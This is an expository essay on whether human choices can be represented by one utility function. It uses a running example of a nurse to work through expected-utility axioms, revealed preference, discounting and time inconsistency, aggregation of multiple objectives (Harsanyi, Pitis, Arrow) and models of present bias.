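# Human decision-making without a single utility function: heuristics, habits, identity and conflicting objectives across timescales

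## What a single utility function would require

A utility function assigns each outcome a number such that a person always chooses the available option with the highest number, or the highest expected number when outcomes are uncertain. Economists built much of consumer theory on this idea, and psychologists and neuroscientists have borrowed it in several forms. Applying it to people is bold because they pursue many aims at once, some over seconds and some over decades, and these aims often conflict.

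A nurse finishing a late shift washes her hands at the ward sink without thinking, which takes seconds. She is hungry and wants a snack within the hour. Weeks ago she planned a gym session for this evening, and she is saving for a house, which will take years. Then a colleague on the next shift phones in sick, and the manager asks who can stay. For two decades the nurse has thought of herself as someone who covers for colleagues. If one utility function describes her, all of these have a place on a single scale, and whatever she does in the next ten minutes is the option that scores highest.

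### Four conditions on her choices

Decision theorists start from preferences, which are comparisons of the form "she would rather have B than A", and ask what pattern these must follow before numbers can represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four axioms.

Completeness requires a person to rank any two options or count them as exactly equal, even options as different as helping a colleague for an evening and adding a hundred pounds to a house fund. Being unable to compare the two violates this condition. It also differs from counting them as equal, because if they were equal, one more pound would make the person prefer the money. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people meet this condition even in everyday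 decisions. They give the example of a university choosing between a strong researcher who teaches badly and a weaker researcher who teaches well, and argue that there is no higher scale of "academic quality" on which the selectors could trade one merit against the other.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If she likes the gym at least as much as an evening on the sofa, and the sofa at least as much as an extra shift, she must like the gym at least as much as the extra shift. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose she would swap the gym for the sofa, the sofa for the shift, and then pay two pounds to swap the shift for the gym. She would end up where she began but two pounds poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle. This is a reason for her to avoid circular preferences, but it doesn't show that she does avoid them.

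For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function, but it records only her order of preference. Any other numbers in the same order would represent that preference equally well, so their averages can't reliably rank gambles. For example, an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of 0 and 5. If the best outcome is rescored from 5 to 10, the order stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins. Comparing gambles requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are, and the other two axioms provide that information.

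Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people who say they would never risk their life for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The axiom is harder to reconcile with the nurse's picture of herself. If she would not accept any chance of letting a colleague down, no finite number can represent how bad that is.

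Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common must not affect the choice between them. If she prefers the gym to the sofa, she must also prefer a coin toss between the gym and an extra shift to a coin toss between the sofa and that same shift. Of the four axioms, independence has the most famous laboratory violations.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks gambles by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's u multiplied by its probability. Her preferences determine u completely except for the choice of zero and unit. Suppose the nurse is indifferent between keeping her rented flat for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the house and a 1/4 chance of losing her savings. If losing her savings has a utility of 0 and the house has a utility of 1, the flat must have a utility of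 3/4. The proof does not assume that she feels or calculates these utilities.

### Reading preferences off choices

An economist can observe what the nurse buys and does, but not her ranking. Revealed preference theory therefore takes her preferences to be whatever her choices show. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because nobody could measure it. Samuelson worked from restrictions on choice alone. For example, if the nurse buys the sandwich when she could have afforded the salad, she should not on another day buy the salad when she could have afforded the sandwich. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the restrictions until they matched everything that ordinal utility theory implied for demand, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite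 set of choices. Economists now fit such a function to the choices they have seen and use it to predict what the person would pick from menus they have not seen.

Inferring a utility function from choices can go wrong when people have false beliefs about their options. Beck describes a diner, Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. If we infer that Sam likes wasabi, we will predict his next meal badly. Similarly, the nurse may skip the gym because she wrongly thinks it shuts at eight. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need a limited amount of psychology to describe the options as the person sees them, but argues that the method is still defensible.

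In another of Thoma's cases, which Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she wants steady nerves for a meeting. To find one consistent preference here, the economist has to redescribe the options as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". That is sensible in this case, but the method sets no limit on how far redescription can go.

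### Adding up rewards over time

The gym and the house need something more, because their costs and benefits fall on different dates. The standard device is a reward function, which gives a number to each situation and action, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each period of delay. The person maximises

V = Σ γᵗ r(t),

where r(t) is the reward t periods from now. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward ten days off counts for about a third of the same reward today.

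If γ is constant, waiting alone does not reverse a person's preference between plans. Suppose going to the gym on Thursday takes the nurse 6 units of effort and brings her 10 units of well-being on Friday. On Monday she values the plan at −6γ³ + 10γ⁴, which is γ³ × (−6 + 10γ), or about 2.2. On Thursday she values it at −6 + 10γ, which is 3. Waiting has divided every term by the same γ³, so the total has grown but cannot have changed sign. The same holds for any two rewards, x after s days and y a further d days later. Their weights are γˢ and γˢ⁺ᵈ, so the common factor γˢ cancels and the choice depends on the gap d but not on s. According to the HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that a person who does not discount the whole future at one constant rate will change plans as the date gets closer. This is called dynamic inconsistency, and the best-known model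 of it puts extra weight on the present ("present bias").

If the nurse planned the gym on Monday and drops it on Thursday, having learned nothing new, does that refute a constant discount factor? Not quite. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to run together:

- Stationarity: her ranking of two dated rewards, as she sees it today, depends on the gap between them and not on how far off they are.
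- Time invariance: she judges rewards by their distance from the present in the same way whatever the date.
- Time consistency: she ranks two dated rewards the same way whichever day someone asks her.

Halevy proves that any two of these imply the third. A constant γ gives stationarity, so it guarantees consistency only if time invariance also holds. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) notes the exception in a footnote, where it says that a person may discount at one constant rate today and at another tomorrow. Suppose the nurse's γ is 0.9 on Monday but 0.5 on Thursday after a hard shift. The session is now worth −6 + 5 = −1, so she goes home. Consistency is also possible without stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a case about wine in which a person's preferences violate stationarity, but the earlier and later selves agree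 on what to drink on day ten.

The formula requires more of her than a constant γ. It values each period separately and adds the results, so what she had yesterday makes no difference to what she wants today. Samuelson, who introduced the formula in 1937, later remarked that yesterday's wine does affect today's choice between wine and milk. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Before the formula, according to Frederick and colleagues, economists from John Rae in 1834 onwards had explained saving by a mixture of motives, including care for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of a pleasure that is physically present. The discounted sum combines all these motives into one rate, and the nurse has to apply that same rate to both the snack and the house.

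### The objection that any behaviour fits

We can construct a utility function for the nurse whatever she does. We can define an "outcome" as the complete history of her evening, then assign 1 to every history in which she acts as she in fact acts and 0 to all the others. Her actions always maximise this function. This works even if her preferences are circular, because "the gym when the alternative was the sofa" and "the gym when the alternative was a shift" can count as different outcomes.

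So the claim is true but of little use. The function is as long as the record of her behaviour. Nobody can write it down until she has acted, and a different function would have fitted just as well had she acted otherwise, so it can't be used to predict what she will do tomorrow. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called the assumption in this form "definitional egoism" and observed that it amounts only to internal consistency. Any behaviour meets that requirement when the descriptions are this fine.

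The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two responses. Some philosophers accept the emptiness and treat expected utility as a way to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires. Others restrict the descriptions, either by ruling on which differences a person can reasonably care about or by trading fit against simplicity. Trading fit against simplicity is the useful approach for an empirical question, and it leads to a better test, which is whether there is a function that is stable, compact and able to predict choices in new situations. For the nurse, the function would need to have roughly the same numbers next month as this month, be much shorter than her diary, and correctly predict her choices on an evening that nobody used to fit it.

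Economists can measure parts of this. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) proposes two measures of a model. Completeness, which is unrelated to the axiom of the same name, is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that the model achieves on real data. If the naive guess has an error of 10, the best possible prediction an error of 4 and the model an error of 5, completeness is 5/6. Restrictiveness is how badly the model fits invented data, drawn at random subject to a few sanity conditions such as a preference for more money over less. The paper applies both measures to prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and misweight probabilities. The real data were the sure sums that subjects considered as good as each of 50 simple lotteries. A version of the theory with only three free parameters captured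 nearly all the predictable variation in these sums, but it also fitted the invented data quite well, which makes its success on the real data somewhat less impressive.

A short formula can still be permissive. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, found that the formulas of expected utility and prospect theory exclude little conceivable behaviour on their own. The parameter values that earlier studies make plausible exclude most of what the formulas leave open. Einsiedler then used those values to predict choices in a new sample, without fitting the theories to it. Expected utility kept 85% of the completeness it has when fitted, prospect theory kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%.

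*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of how well models predict in new situations. It estimated models on some groups of subjects and tested them on others. Flexible machine-learning methods usually did slightly better than the economic models within a single group, but the economic models did better across groups. Prospect theory's error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 times the best achievable (5th to 95th percentile), compared with 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The gap almost disappeared when both groups had faced the same lotteries, so the economic models had an advantage mainly when the lotteries differed.

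That is respectable evidence for compact models of choice, but it comes from a setting that favors them. Prospect theory itself departs from expected utility, and pricing two-prize lotteries for money is very different from a tired nurse deciding whether to go to the gym or cover for a colleague.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who deny that humans have a single utility function may mean that no stable and compact function predicts what people choose. In principle, we can settle this by observing their choices.

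They may instead mean that the mind does not compute any such quantity. Walasek and Brown point out that economists in the tradition of Milton Friedman need only suppose that people choose "as if" they maximised utility, while in many psychological models the decision-maker combines everything into one value signal, which neuroscientists can look for. Either claim can be true without the other. The nurse's hand-washing may fit a utility function well even though it is a habit and she does not weigh any options at the sink. Her brain might also put a single value on each option at every moment, but use a different scale at the end of a shift than at the start.

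The remaining dispute is over whether people ought to have a single utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes how people are disposed to choose from how they ought to choose, but the same mathematics is used to study both. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, notes that neoclassical economists use expected utility to explain, predict and prescribe. Sen objected that economists let one ordering stand for a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices, and asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" When the nurse stays on for her colleague, her choice may well conflict with her own welfare.

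No experiment can refute the money pump argument as a claim about what people should do. But it still matters whether people see their own departures from the theory as mistakes, and discounting is unusual in this respect. Frederick and colleagues observe that many of the familiar violations of expected utility break principles that people believe they should uphold, whereas people who depart from the discounted sum don't generally think they have made a mistake.

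## Theory: when several objectives can be merged into one

The nurse could rank her options by what they do for her health, again by what they do for her savings, and a third time by how well they fit her picture of someone who covers for colleagues. Even if each ranking satisfies the four axioms on its own, whether she can have a single utility function depends on how the rankings relate to each other.

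### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known positive result comes from welfare economics. John Harsanyi asked in 1955 how a planner should choose on behalf of a population. He proved that if every individual and the planner have expected-utility preferences, a mild condition of unanimity forces the planner to add up the individuals' utilities. Economists and philosophers have argued ever since about what this means for ethics, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts, but the mathematics doesn't require the "individuals" to be people. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), for example, applies the tools of aggregation to one person's conflicting selves at different dates. We can equally well put the nurse's objectives in place of the individuals, and then the theorem needs three assumptions:

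- Her ranking of gambles by each single objective satisfies the four axioms, so each objective has a utility function u₁, u₂ and so on.
- Her overall ranking of gambles satisfies the four axioms too.
- If two gambles score equally on every objective, she is indifferent between them.

Her overall utility must then be a weighted sum, U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, plus a constant that makes no difference to her choices. By the last assumption, U can depend only on the scores. On each objective, an even gamble between two options has the average of their scores, and its overall utility is the average of their overall utilities. A function that always turns averages into averages has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

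The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but we have to find them from her choices. If health and savings are each measured from 0 to 1, and she is indifferent between a certainty of the full gain in health and a 40% chance of the full gain in savings, then health has 0.4 times the weight of savings.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about her overall ranking. It presupposes that she can already compare any two gambles across objectives, which is much of what we wanted to find out. It can also fail for reasons of fairness, as Peter Diamond objected in 1967. To adapt his objection to the nurse, suppose two colleagues need the evening off and she can cover for only one. She may be indifferent between them and still prefer tossing a coin to picking one, because the coin gives each a fair chance. A weighted sum gives the coin toss the average of the two options' scores, so the toss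 can't score higher than both.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Harsanyi's theorem deals with gambles seen from a single moment. New trouble starts when the same person has to choose again tomorrow. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its weight halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each objective taken alone is perfectly consistent. Adding them gives these totals:

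| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

On Monday, the best plan is to play that day and work from Tuesday. On Tuesday, the person faces the same rewards and discount factors, so the best plan is to play that day and work from Wednesday. If she recalculates every morning, she plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

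Comparing single days shows why. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so she prefers to work tomorrow and on every later day. But when tomorrow arrives, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so she prefers to play. In Halevy's terms, her preferences are time-invariant but not stationary, so they cannot be consistent.

The average of the two discount functions describes someone who is impatient about the near future but more patient about the distant future. It falls from 1 to 0.70 after one day, 0.53 after two and about 0.43 after three. Each day's weight is a larger share of the previous day's (70%, then 76%, then 81%). β–δ discounting, the usual model of present bias, has a similar shape, although nothing in this example gives the present special weight.

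Economists had found the same effect in groups. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) cites Jackson and Yariv (2015) for the point that a benevolent planner can become inconsistent merely by combining the preferences of people with different discount rates. The same problem arises in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), where a firm sets dividends for shareholders who differ in patience.

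Pitis proved that better weights would not help. Suppose two plans begin with the same action and differ only from tomorrow. Let Δ₁ be the difference between them in play and Δ₂ the difference in work, both measured from tomorrow. Harsanyi's theorem supplies one set of weights, so the merged comparison is

tomorrow: w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂
today: 0.5w₁Δ₁ + 0.9w₂Δ₂.

Consistency requires these two expressions to have the same sign for every pair of plans. Since both are linear, today's expression must be a fixed multiple γ of tomorrow's. But γ would have to be 0.5 for plans that differ only in play and 0.9 for plans that differ only in work. The contradiction disappears only if one of the weights is zero, which means dropping that objective. Pitis allows the merged discount factor to vary with the situation and the action, but this doesn't help because the conflict arises within a single situation and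 action.

On Monday the person still has a utility function over complete plans, given by the totals in the table. The result shows only that no Markovian reward, meaning one that depends just on the current situation and action, can represent both objectives and lead her to carry out Monday's plan.

A reward that depends on the past solves this problem, and Pitis shows that one extra parameter per objective is enough. Each day, the weight of each objective is multiplied by its own discount factor. On Tuesday the weight of play has fallen to 0.5 and that of work to 0.9, so a day of play scores 0.25 and a day of work 0.27. These are the same scores as when she looked ahead on Monday, and she goes to work because it scores higher.

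The formula is an odd description of people. After ten days, play has about 1/350 of its original weight relative to work, so the person will hardly ever choose it again when the two conflict. Her choices also depend on when the count began, which the formula doesn't specify. If she restarts it each Monday, she plays one day a week, and if she restarts it each morning, she plays every day.

The memory required can be modest. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. They can pay $1 million each to expand, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would do best by expanding at once and Bob by never expanding. Expanding at once gives a joint discounted total of $13.0 million, never expanding gives $13.5 million,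 and waiting exactly two years gives about $14.1 million. The hotel is the same in all three years, so a rule based only on its current state cannot produce "wait, wait, expand", but one that also counts the years can. Bahmani and colleagues prove that such counting rules are always enough to maximise the total, though here too the owners must stick to the original count, because if they recalculate each year they will always want to wait two more.

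### Three rankings and a cycle

Discounted sums assume that the nurse can put numbers on each objective and weigh them against each other. Suppose she has only rankings. She is choosing between jobs at a hospital, a clinic and a hospice, and ranks them as follows:

| Job | Pay | Place | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Clinic | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Hospice | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

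A natural rule is to prefer whichever job is better on more criteria. The hospital beats the clinic on pay and interest, and the clinic beats the hospice on pay and place, but the hospice beats the hospital on place and interest. Each criterion ranks the three jobs consistently, yet combining the rankings with this rule produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in majority voting in 1785.

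May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people's preferences often have this structure and that utility theory therefore cannot represent them even approximately. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the experiment behind this claim. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners whose rankings on intelligence, beauty and wealth followed the pattern in the table above. The students saw the partners two at a time, on separate occasions, and could not say they were indifferent. Seventeen of them (27%) chose in a cycle, the same one that results from always preferring the partner who is better on two of the three traits.

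Critics blamed the lack of an option to express indifference. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose similarly attributed nearly all the cycles in his own study to carelessness and near-ties. He had asked 74 students to judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and only three students avoided cycles. When he repeated the test two months later, however, more than 90% of the original cycles did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together.

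Random choice would not explain May's result, because it would produce cycles in both directions. But a student who judged by intelligence, beauty or wealth alone, and made one mistake on the pair furthest apart on that criterion, would also produce the cycle May found. Without repeated choices, it is hard to tell such mistakes from May's mechanism. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports an experiment with repeated choices between potential romantic partners. Cycles were rare, and models with transitive preferences described most participants best. May's mechanism is sound, but 17 students are weak evidence that it governs much of what people do.

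### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which he proved for voters around 1950, limits which rules the nurse could use to avoid the cycle that comes from counting wins. Applied to criteria instead of voters, the theorem shows that with at least three options, no rule can meet all five conditions given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The rule must work for any rankings by pay, place and interest. It must always produce an ordering and never a cycle. A job that is better on every criterion must come out ahead. No single criterion may settle every comparison regardless of the others. The comparison of two jobs must depend only on how the criteria rank those two.

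Dropping the last one creates a problem, which Walasek and Brown illustrate with three flats ranked on seven criteria. The first flat is best on three criteria and the other two are best on two each, so the first seems the obvious choice. Then somebody else takes the second flat. Neither remaining flat has changed, but the third now seems the better choice because it beats the first on four of the seven criteria.

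The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not apply to one person's decision when the criteria are moral values. She reasoned that a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for combining moral values need not handle every possible ranking. Her argument is less convincing for pay and location, because a job-seeker doesn't know which vacancies will come up and would like a method that handles any combination they offer.

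A better escape is to use more information than rankings contain. Suppose the nurse grades each job on each criterion and compares the middle grades. The hospital gets "excellent" for pay, "good" for interest and "poor" for place, so its middle grade is "good". If the clinic and the hospice both have a middle grade of "acceptable", the hospital wins, even though the rankings are still those in the table. Median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But it assumes that "good" means the same level for pay as it does for interest. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the size of each difference is not enough unless the measurements are also comparable with each other. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem come from similar information, since a person who can rank every gamble across her objectives has already fixed the rates at which she trades one for another.

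### Choosing by several orderings

We could instead let the nurse have more than one ordering. A single ordering can explain someone's choices only if removing an option she did not choose never changes her choice. For people who violate this condition, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) propose a collection of orderings in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. The collection explains a person's choices if, from every menu, she chooses the best item according to at least one of the orderings.

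Two orderings are enough to explain the cycle of jobs. Hospital–hospice–clinic explains why she takes the hospital over the clinic, and clinic–hospice–hospital explains the other two choices. But two orderings are enough to explain any behaviour with three options. With n options, we can always write n orderings that each put a different option on top and pick whichever one fits her choice, and n − 1 are enough if we choose them carefully. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of orderings that explains a given pattern of choice, and a small number is informative only when there are many options. Even then, the model does not predict what she will choose from a new menu unless we know which ordering applies.

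In a related family of models, a person has several utility functions and combines them in a way that may depend on the menu. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* measures how much behavior such models can explain by counting a person's "mistakes", or departures from consistent choice. Under an assumption about scale, at most five utility functions, or "reasons", are generally needed per mistake. Explaining ten mistakes could therefore take up to fifty utility functions, and a model that large might be no more useful than a list of the person's choices.

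### Leaving some options unranked

All the rules so far are meant to rank every pair of options. In 1962 Robert Aumann questioned whether a rational person has to do this, and developed expected utility theory without the completeness axiom. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a person who satisfies the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, acts as though she had a set of utility functions. She considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

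Say the nurse has two such functions, one that favours pay and one that favours interest. The hospital scores 7 on the first and 4 on the second, the hospice 5 and 6, and the clinic 3 and 3. She prefers both the hospital and the hospice to the clinic, but does not rank those two against each other. A small rise in hospital pay lifts the hospital's scores to 7.5 and 4.2. This makes the hospital better than it was, but she still does not rank it against the hospice. The model predicts that she will not take the clinic while either of the others is open to her, but not which of those two she will choose.

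*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that a weaker form of Harsanyi's result holds without the continuity and completeness axioms. The sum is essentially the same, but utilities may be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. We can still add the lists, but if two options' totals are each higher in a different position, the sum doesn't rank the options.

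Walasek and Brown suggest why people might have gaps like these. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they separate comparing objects from comparing values. Two objects are comparable only with respect to some "covering value". Chalk and cheese, for example, are comparable as gifts. Two values are incommensurable if there is no higher scale on which to compare them. In the university's choice between the stronger researcher and the better teacher, they argue that a lead of 22 in h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) can neither outweigh nor fail to outweigh a lead of 3 points out of 10 in teaching. Trade-offs do make sense within a single covering value. For example, a candidate's extraversion might make up for a lack of conscientiousness in teaching. But the same two traits would need different weights for research, so a model with one set of weights cannot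 be right when both values matter.

They admit that a negative is difficult to prove, but argue that many puzzling findings become less puzzling if there is no common scale. For example, the amount people pay for relief from pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. This is some evidence against a common scale, but it is also consistent with one when the sums are large enough to change what a pound is worth to someone.

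### Do trade-offs reveal a common scale?

One reply is that people do choose between such things, often easily. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist, imagined a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection whose treatment would raise the chance of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, and Baron concluded that she can weigh one risk against the other. Walasek and Brown answer that she could make the same choice by following a rule that avoids trade-offs, such as "treat the more dangerous condition".

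A series of cases might distinguish these accounts where one easy case can't. If we raised the risk of miscarriage step by step, she would presumably refuse at some point. If the risk at which she refused rose smoothly as the infection became more dangerous, she would, for prediction purposes, be trading the risk of miscarriage against the danger of the infection. If it stayed fixed, a simple rule would describe her better.

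In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds argues more directly against inferring a common scale from choices. An agent who wants both income and love will sometimes have to choose between them. Saying that the choice reveals an exchange rate is circular unless that rate also predicts what the agent does in another context. Edmonds compares this to chess, where players judge positions by the number of pieces, control of the centre and time on the clock, and weigh these differently from one position to the next. Chess is an awkward example, because the chance of winning gives all these indicators a common scale, and a good player's weighting should change with the position. Income and love have no equally clear common scale. Still, those who deny that a scale exists also need to test their view by prediction, because a shifting exchange rate may mean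 either that there is no scale or only that we have left out part of the situation.

Walasek and Brown argue that biological fitness need not unify people's objectives as winning does in chess. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but in their view it could have given people a liking for symmetrical faces and another for high-calorie drinks without any ability to trade one off against the other.

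### When the sure-loss argument fails

A harder objection is that a person without a single scale can trade her way into a certain loss. A money pump does this to someone with circular preferences, but gaps in a ranking are enough. Suppose the nurse has an offer from the hospital with a £100 joining bonus. She cannot rank it against the hospice job, so she agrees when a recruiter suggests swapping. Later the recruiter offers her the hospital job without the bonus. She cannot rank that against the hospice job either, and she swaps back. She has lost £100, although neither swap gave her a job she liked less than the one she gave up.

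But nothing in her preferences forces her to make these swaps. She can refuse the last one because it would leave her with something worse than an option she already gave up. This policy protects her without filling the gaps in her ranking. It does require her to remember what she gave up, much as Pitis's consistent planner has to remember how long ago the plan began.

Foresight can protect someone whose preferences really are circular. If the person in the cycle of gym, sofa and extra shift knows that all three offers are coming, she can see while on the sofa that accepting the shift will leave her at the gym and two pounds poorer. She prefers the sofa to that, so she declines the shift. This works only if she knows when the offers will end, because foresight can fail against a trader who keeps coming back.

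The argument also fails when the person's wants have changed between trades. Someone who buys chips when hungry and then pays to swap the rest for a sorbet when thirsty has spent money but got what she wanted both times. The argument also requires a trader who knows the person's preferences and controls the right options. Walasek and Brown cite a review by Hal Arkes and colleagues (2016) which found little evidence that incoherent choices damage people's wealth, health or happiness. They suggest that in everyday life it is usually clear which value matters, so the opportunity for such trades seldom arises.

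Pitis's player does worse by her own first-day valuation even without a trader to exploit her. Each morning she abandons the previous day's plan, so she ends up playing forever. That is worth 1.00 by that valuation, compared with the 3.20 she could have had. Playing forever is still the best possible plan for play, so it is a loss overall only if we accept the first day's way of adding play to work.

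## Theory: models of conflict between present and future

Pitis's player abandons her plan every morning because she combines two objectives with different discount factors. A person with only one objective can do the same, depending on how she discounts the future. Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that only exponential discounting rules this out.

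### Why plans unravel

A constant discount factor keeps the nurse to her plans, as in the gym example, and Strotz proved that no other kind of discounting does. Let D(s) be the weight she puts on something s days away, and suppose she is dividing a treat between Thursday and Friday. Her division depends on the ratio D(4)/D(3) on Monday but on D(1)/D(0) on Thursday. She will stick to Monday's division whatever the treat only if all such ratios are equal, that is, if her discount factor is constant.

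The proof assumes that weights depend on distance from the present. Strotz gives the contrasting example of a man who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That weight depends on the calendar date, so it doesn't change as the day approaches and causes no inconsistency.

Strotz thought that people who don't notice the problem become spendthrifts. Those who do notice can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. He took his own annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they value keeping their options open because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities.

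### Two formulas for impatience

Psychologists who studied delayed rewards, at first in animals, arrived at a hyperbola:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where t is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Waiting from today until tomorrow halves a reward's value, but waiting from the tenth day to the eleventh takes off only a twelfth.

Economists more often use the β–δ formula:

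U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is today's utility, δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, between 0 and 1, scales down all future utility. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) introduced this formula to describe how one generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to the successive selves of one person, treating them as players in a game. Laibson chose the formula because it approximates the hyperbola and is much easier to work with.

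The β–δ model doesn't imitate the hyperbola perfectly. Suppose the nurse can have 10 units of something or, four days later, 14 units. With the hyperbola and k = 1, she prefers the larger reward when the smaller one is ten days off (discounted values of 0.93 against 0.91), but the smaller one when it is two days off (3.3 against 2). A β–δ nurse can switch only when the smaller reward becomes part of "now", because until then β multiplies both rewards. So a reversal between two future rewards counts against β–δ, provided we know how long "now" lasts. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list the length of "now" as an open question.

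A person can have a falling discount rate without being in conflict with herself. Suppose every promised reward has some fixed daily chance of falling through, but she doesn't know what the chance is. If a promise has held for ten days, the chance is probably low, so an eleventh day adds little risk. Her discounting then looks hyperbolic, but she is only being sensible about risk. Ericson and Laibson also describe models in which people misperceive time or forecast the future poorly. People in these models are impatient about the present but have no reason to restrict their later choices.

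### A task that is always better tomorrow

Suppose a task costs the nurse 7 units of effort on the day she does it and brings her 8 units of benefit the next day. Let β = 0.75 and δ = 1. The day before, both effort and benefit lie in the future, so β multiplies both:

0.75 × (−7 + 8) = +0.75.

On the day itself, the effort is immediate and only the benefit shrinks:

−7 + 0.75 × 8 = −1.

She plans to do the task and then doesn't. This reversal happens whenever the cost is below the benefit but above β times the benefit, here between 6 and 8.

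If the task is available every day and the nurse doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, she decides each evening to do it tomorrow and never does it. Foresight alone doesn't help, because on any given day the task still scores −1 and skipping it scores 0. But a nurse who foresees the change would, the evening before, give up anything worth less than 0.75 to force herself to do the task. A nurse who doesn't foresee it would give up nothing, because she expects to do the task anyway.

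Partial awareness may not be enough to change behavior. A nurse whose β is 0.75 but who believes it is 0.9 expects to value tomorrow's benefit at 7.2, more than the cost of 7. She therefore predicts that she will do the task and sees no need to bind herself. Unless her estimate of β is below 7/8, she behaves like someone with no insight.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call people who foresee their own present bias "sophisticated" and those who don't "naive". They show that foresight can help or harm. In one example, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in order. In another, the person has a coupon for just one of the same four films. In both, β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

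| Person | Film missed to write the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | First (3) | Fourth (13) |
| Sophisticated | Second (5) | First (3) |
| Naive | Fourth (13) | Third (8) |

On the first Saturday, the naive person compares missing a film worth 3 that day with missing one worth 5 the next week, which feels like 2.5, so she puts off the report. She puts it off again on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person knows that she would put the report off on the third Saturday. So on the second, she compares missing a film worth 5 now with missing the best one later, which feels like 6.5, and writes the report.

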